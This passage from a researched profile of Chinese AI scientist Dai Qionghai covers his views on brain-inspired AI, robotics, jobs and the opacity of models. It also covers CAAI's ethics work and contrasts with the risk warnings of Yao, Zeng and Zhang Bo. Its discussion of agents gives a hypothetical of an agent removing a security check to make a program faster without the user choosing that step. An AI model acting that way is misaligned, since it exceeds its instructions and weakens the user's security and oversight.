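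The programme's direct contribution to AI was small. IARPA reports that in 2019 an algorithm informed by neuroscience outperformed the state of the art in a proof of concept, and that by the end the teams had delivered pattern-recognition algorithms that coped better with noise. The original hope was for human-like performance from a few examples, but IARPA does not report that anyone achieved it. In the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*, the initiative's director, John Ngai, wrote that the answer to whether AI can learn from the brain was now "closer to 'yes'", but he still expected the benefits to AI to come later. AI has so far helped neuroscience more than the reverse. For example, *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes a network, trained on the mouse's recorded responses, that helps researchers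 relate what neurons do to their anatomy.

### Vertical development, cats and a clumsy robot

By July 2025 Dai was also talking about nearer-term priorities. He tied the move from "horizontal" to "vertical" development to China's technological competition with other countries. Li does not explain the two terms in his report. In Chinese discussions of AI, "vertical" often refers to a particular industry, and Andrew Yao used "vertical fields" this way at the 2023 Shanghai conference. Dai may have meant industrial applications, deeper technical work on what already exists, or both. Any of these is more practical than waiting for a theory of cognition, and close to what he told the Shenzhen forum in 2026 about solving real problems.

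He also called sensors the foundation of AI, because they turn the physical world into data. His examples were robots and self-driving cars, which use cameras and lidar. A lidar unit measures distance by timing the echo of a light pulse, which takes about 67 billionths of a second to return from an object ten metres away. Dai's point is hard to dispute for machines that move around, but it is too broad as a description of AI in general, since language models are trained mostly on text that people had already written.

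Dai then argued that computer vision resembles the vision of cats rather than humans, so it can locate and identify things but struggles with more complex problems. The link to cats goes back to the late 1950s, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells responded to an edge at one angle in one place, and others to the same edge anywhere in a small area. Convolutional networks, the standard tool of computer vision in the 2010s, similarly slide small filters across the whole image and then pool the results from neighbouring positions.

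The use of cat vision as a model is a poor explanation for the limits of machine vision, though. Hubel and Wiesel found similar cells in monkeys, whose vision is much closer to ours, so engineers who had started from primates would probably have built much the same network. Many newer systems instead use transformers, which were first designed for machine translation. They cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to each other.

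Dai's best illustration was a video of a humanoid robot that could somersault and climb mountains but failed to put objects on a table when obstacles were in the way. A somersault is the same movement every time, and a robot can practise it millions of times in simulation, so it is easier for a robot than it looks. To put a cup down on a crowded table, the robot has to detect what is in the way, find another route and control its grip, and the table is different each time.

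Robot acrobatics had advanced quickly before Dai spoke. Feng, in the South China Morning Post, traced the progress from a Boston Dynamics robot's backflip off a box in 2017 to the first frontflip by a humanoid, made by the Chinese company EngineAI. In March 2026 the Beijing Municipal Government (2026) announced that a control system from a Beijing institute had succeeded in more than 90% of tests across a range of highly dynamic movements. Robots have also become better at handling objects. By late 2026, robots running general-purpose AI models were doing useful picking and packing in factory trials, although they were less dependable when the task or the surroundings varied. The gap in Dai's video existed in 2025, but conventional training has been closing it.

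### The case for scaling

People who doubt that AI needs neuroscience can point to its recent progress. CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告 (2025 年)* (2026), an industry review from a Chinese government research institute, attributes this progress to reinforcement learning in real environments, models that handle text and images together, and better data. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. By late 2026, models built with larger training runs and methods like these had proved famous open conjectures and could finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, and none of this required a map of a brain circuit. If cognition means reasoning, engineers have produced a great deal of it without the biology that Dai expected to need.

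Reinforcement learning, however, owes something to research on how animals learn. Andrew Barto, who shared a Turing Award for developing it, told a Beijing conference in June 2026 that new findings about the brain's reward system would guide its next round of development, according to 智东西's *智源大会连甩1个大脑3个大模型4个智能体* (2026). Others in China also favour brain-inspired research. Pu notes in *Initiate interdisciplinary brainstorming, promote cross-disciplinary integration in neuroscience* that the science ministry launched a national programme on brain science and brain-inspired research in 2021. A talk abstract from the Chinese Academy of Sciences lists features of the brain worth borrowing, including a wider variety of neurons, wiring that changes with use, and ways to consolidate or erase memories. It is more specific than anything the newspapers have reported from Dai. Guo Yandong, who heads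 a robot company and so has a commercial interest, made a similar case in Gasgoo's *Brain-like intelligence would be key direction for next-gen robot brains* (2026).

Efficiency is the strongest remaining argument for Dai's side. A child learns to talk from perhaps tens of millions of words, while a large model trains on trillions, and the brain runs on 20 or 30 watts. The comparison somewhat overstates the brain's advantage, because evolution shaped much of what the child's brain can do before birth. It still shows that learning from far less data and energy is physically possible, but not that a detailed circuit map is the way to achieve it. The ideas that AI has borrowed successfully, from the cat's visual cortex and from animal learning, were simple ones that researchers found with single electrodes and behavioural experiments.

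The maps will also take time. A whole mouse brain is about 500 times the size of the MICrONS sample, and Ngai expects the American project to spend many years mapping one. If cognitive intelligence depends on such maps, 2033 seems too early to expect it.

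## AI risk, ethics and governance

Dai has said much less in public about the dangers of AI than about its hardware. His most direct remarks on the dangers come from his Beijing talk in July 2025. According to Li, he dismissed concerns that AI would replace human tasks, because current large language models cannot make decisions autonomously and depend heavily on human input. He also said that deep learning models are so complex and nonlinear that their inner workings are hard to explain. Li does not report how Dai connected the two points. They are in tension, since many people worry about AI because nobody can fully explain it.

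### Human input and human jobs

The argument about jobs seems to assume that a machine can take over a task only if it can decide for itself what to do. The history of automatic telephone exchanges suggests otherwise. They did nothing until a caller dialed, yet they put most switchboard operators out of work. A tool can also reduce the need for workers without taking over anyone's whole job. If a large model lets one translator do the work of four, and customers order no more translations than before, an agency needs only a quarter of its translators, even though humans still make every decision.

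Dai may have meant the narrower claim that AI would not soon take over whole occupations. That was a reasonable view in mid-2025, and he was speaking only of the models available then, but the claim has to be rechecked as models change.

A language model on its own only continues a text. To make an agent, engineers put the model inside a program that runs in a loop. The user sets a goal, and the model writes a first step, such as a command to search some files. The program carries out the command and adds the result to the text, and the model writes the next step. One sentence from the user can lead to hundreds of steps that no person chose. The idea of such agents was familiar at Dai's university, Tsinghua, when he spoke. An earlier overview of large models from Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research describes models becoming agents that plan tasks, write code and use tools by themselves.

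By late 2026 such agents could finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. People still chose the projects, so Dai was partly right about human input. The claim that the agents make no decisions is much harder to defend, because an agent working alone for that long has to choose a method, decide when to abandon it and judge whether the result is good enough.

Human input also does not guarantee human control, because an instruction rarely lists everything an agent must leave alone. For example, an agent asked to make a slow program run faster might remove a security check that takes time. The user never chose that step and might not notice it.

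Wu Hequan, like Dai a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, holds a similar view of language models but is more worried about agents. In an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026), he described large models as statistical systems that produce the most probable output and lack genuine perception. The interview was about how to reduce the risks of agents, which can do damage without understanding the world if someone has connected them to tools.

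In a speech in Shenzhen in September 2026, Dai mentioned agents as one way AI is moving into industry. The report of the speech does not show whether he had changed his mind about autonomy.

### Opaque models

If every step in a neural network were linear, each input would have a fixed effect on the output, and anyone could read that effect from a table. The nonlinear functions between the layers prevent this. Suppose an artificial neuron has two inputs, *a* and *b*, and its output is

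max(0, *a* + *b* − 1)

Raising *a* from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 if *b* is 1 but changes nothing if *b* is 0, so how much *a* matters depends on *b*. A large model contains a vast number of such units, and most of them take their inputs from other units. Its developers can look up every number inside it and still not know why it gave a particular answer.

The difficulty of explaining models is compatible with Dai's claim that they depend on people. A chess program built on a neural network is hard to explain, and it also does nothing until its opponent moves. But the difficulty gives people less reason to be confident about what a model cannot do. If nobody can work out a model's limits from its internal numbers, people have to test it, and tests cover only the situations that someone thought to try. The difficulty also makes human input a weaker safeguard, because a person who has to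 approve decisions without knowing the reasons for them may approve almost everything.

The two remarks could support each other. If a hospital refused to let a model choose treatments because nobody could explain its choices, doctors would keep their jobs. On this reading, people stay in charge because they have good reason not to hand over decisions. This position is sensible, but it differs from the one Li reports, and it would protect jobs only as long as employers held to it.

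Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China who is also at Tsinghua, drew a much more worrying conclusion from the same difficulty. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three Chinese researchers, quotes his speech at an internet conference in Wuzhen in 2022. People had expected to lose control of robots only when machines came close to human intelligence, Zhang said, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He wanted laws and public scrutiny to deal with deliberate misuse. To prevent accidents, he recommended rigorous evaluation and supervision at every stage from research to use. Zhang has a commercial reason to stress the problem, because he is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, but Dai acknowledged the same weakness three years after the speech.

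### The 2020 speeches and the question of regulation

Dai opened the association's Global Artificial Intelligence Technology Conference (GAITC) in Hangzhou on 25 July 2020. According to the association's account, which Tsinghua University republished, he compared AI with steam power and electricity and expected it to bring unprecedented changes to human society and life. The comparison is consistent with his later remark about jobs, because the industrial revolution created work as well as destroying it. But it destroyed a good deal of work, so the comparison is a poor reason to dismiss concern about jobs.

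In his keynote at the same conference, Dai said that AI was still strong only at specific tasks. He argued that intelligence develops through contact with the world, so AI needs some kind of body to interact with its surroundings and with people. He also called for new ways to test AI, because the Turing test no longer suited what AI had become. In that test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine passes if a judge exchanging written messages with it cannot tell it from a person. Dai's criticism still seems sound, since according to the overview from Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, ChatGPT was the first system to pass the test, yet true general intelligence is ten or even twenty years away.

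Dai seems to have been thinking about how to measure intelligence. The account doesn't mention ethics, regulation or testing for dangerous abilities. Better tests would also help regulators, who need to know what a model can do before deciding who may use it.

Dai has no known public statements on AI regulation or misuse from any other occasion either. This is not evidence that he opposes regulation or thinks it unnecessary. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting the Party line but have considerable freedom to comment where the leadership has not settled on a policy. What they say is therefore some guide to their views, and a much better one than what they leave out, since an engineer may simply prefer to talk about engineering.

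No AI proposal that Dai made as a political adviser has turned up, nor has any official response to one. According to China Daily's *Guardrails needed for AI growth* (2025), other members of the CPPCC and deputies to the National People's Congress, China's legislature, warned at the annual meetings in March 2025 that AI needed more regulation to prevent abuse.

### The association's ethics committee

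CAAI's work on ethics began before Dai became its chairman. In 2018 Chen Xiaoping, director of the robotics laboratory at the University of Science and Technology of China, took charge of setting up the association's ethics committee and drafting guidelines, according to Xinhua's *China addresses building ethical AI* (2019). Li Deyi, who then headed CAAI, told the 2019 GAITC in Nanjing that he had great expectations of the committee.

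Chen's plan had three levels. The first was the basic mission of AI, which would stay the same for a long time. The second was ethical rules that followed from the mission, and the third was compulsory codes for particular applications, including technical norms, product standards and industry regulations. For a robot that looks after old people, for example, the mission might be to improve life in old age, a rule might protect privacy, and a code might forbid the robot to store video from the bedroom. Chen also wanted mechanisms for putting the guidelines into practice. The compulsory codes were the hardest part for a learned society to deliver, because it had no regulatory powers.

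Chen, the association's ethics specialist, argued that AI ethics should aim to maximise benefits as well as restrain harmful uses, and he wanted AI to help with problems such as an ageing population and the uneven distribution of resources. In 2019 he also treated job losses as an open problem, asking how to balance the gains from automation against the social harm of unemployment. The association's chairman reportedly dismissed the worry about jobs in 2025.

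The committee had foreign contacts from early on. Scholars from Japan, the United States and the Netherlands discussed its subject with Xinhua, and Chen said research leaders at Microsoft and at Jinri Toutiao, a Chinese news app, supported his plan. The committee later held a forum in Hangzhou and online with Peking University's Berggruen Research Center. The Berggruen Institute's *Ethics in Digital Governance* gives the forum's theme as how to apply widely accepted principles, such as privacy, safety and transparency, at the technical and cultural levels. The forum took place on 6 June, but the year is uncertain, so it is unclear whether Dai was chairman at the time.

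The committee was still active under Dai in 2024, when a paper on large models and innovation in industry, *大模型的逻辑增强与人工智能驱动的行业创新* (Chen, 2024), listed Chen as head of CAAI's committee on AI ethics and governance. Xinhua's name for the committee in 2019 did not include "governance", so its role may have widened. Chen has also worked on the problem of explanation that Dai raised in Beijing. In the paper, he sets out a theory of how large models predict which things go together and uses it to account for their strange behaviour.

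Dai chaired an association that had an ethics committee and scheduled a forum on the safety of large models for its December 2026 conference. The committee's ideas came from Chen, and it is unclear whether the committee ever finished its guidelines or what part, if any, Dai played in its work. No standard or statement on AI ethics issued in Dai's name has been found.

The China AI Safety and Development Association, which is separate from the similarly named CAAI, has become more prominent in work on the most advanced models. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the association's arrival as a pivotal moment for China's governance of frontier AI.

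### Yao, Zeng and extreme risk

Two Chinese scientists of comparable standing have spoken of much greater dangers. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner and a dean at Tsinghua, spoke at the same Shanghai conference as Dai in 2023. That October he convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* reports that the participants, meeting near Oxford, called for coordinated global action on safety research and governance to prevent uncontrolled frontier AI development. According to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the project's own site, Yao signed the Oxford statement and the 2024 statements from Beijing and Venice. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also signed all three. The newspaper reports on Dai do not mention the dialogues,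 so it is unclear whether he signed any of the statements.

The fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, dealt with more immediate dangers. Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research reports that participants agreed on a statement warning of AI-driven cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. They expected that, on current trends, groups with little technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year. Dai's point about human input does not reduce this risk, because a criminal who uses a model to break into a power company supplies the input, and a more obedient model would do more harm.

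Zeng has been blunter about the long term. Eleven days after Dai's Shanghai talk in July 2023, he told the United Nations Security Council that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. He added that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and that finding such reasons might take decades. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. Zeng also signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, and a statement on AI risk from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. These details come from MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American institute that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, was looking for signs of concern in China, so its selection does not show how common Zeng's view is there. Zeng does, however,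 sit on China's national expert committee on AI governance, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1*, and by November 2025 he was dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, according to Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All*.

Dai's and Zeng's views are compatible, because Dai was describing the models of 2025 and Zeng mainly systems that do not yet exist. But their timelines are in tension. Dai predicted in 2023 that cognitive intelligence would start in about ten years. If Zeng is right that making very capable AI safe may take decades, the safety work would have to begin long before machines show the independence that Dai found missing.

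Yao and Zeng emphasize international cooperation on safety, while Dai told the Beijing meeting that AI should strengthen China's competitive position. A government can pursue both aims, as China says it does, but they conflict when a safety measure would slow development and a rival might not adopt it.

An interest in brain-inspired AI does not explain the difference. Huang Tiejun of Peking University argued in 2015 that engineers could match or surpass the human brain by building a machine that imitates it, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* He was hopeful about the result but admitted that people might meet either angels or devils. In 2021 he and six colleagues listed the difficulty of interpreting models among the main sources of risk from artificial general intelligence, and he later signed the pause letter too. Huang has since said that the answer is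 to strengthen defences rather than hold back AI's abilities, a position that someone as enthusiastic about the technology as Dai could also hold.

Similar warnings have come from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), where Dai is one of the chief scientists. On 30 April 2026 its dean, Xue Lan, spoke at a public meeting on Capitol Hill in Washington, where American and Chinese scholars jointly warned of potential existential risks from AI. Senator Bernie Sanders convened the meeting, which I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026) describes. Dai's role at the institute does not commit him to its dean's statements.
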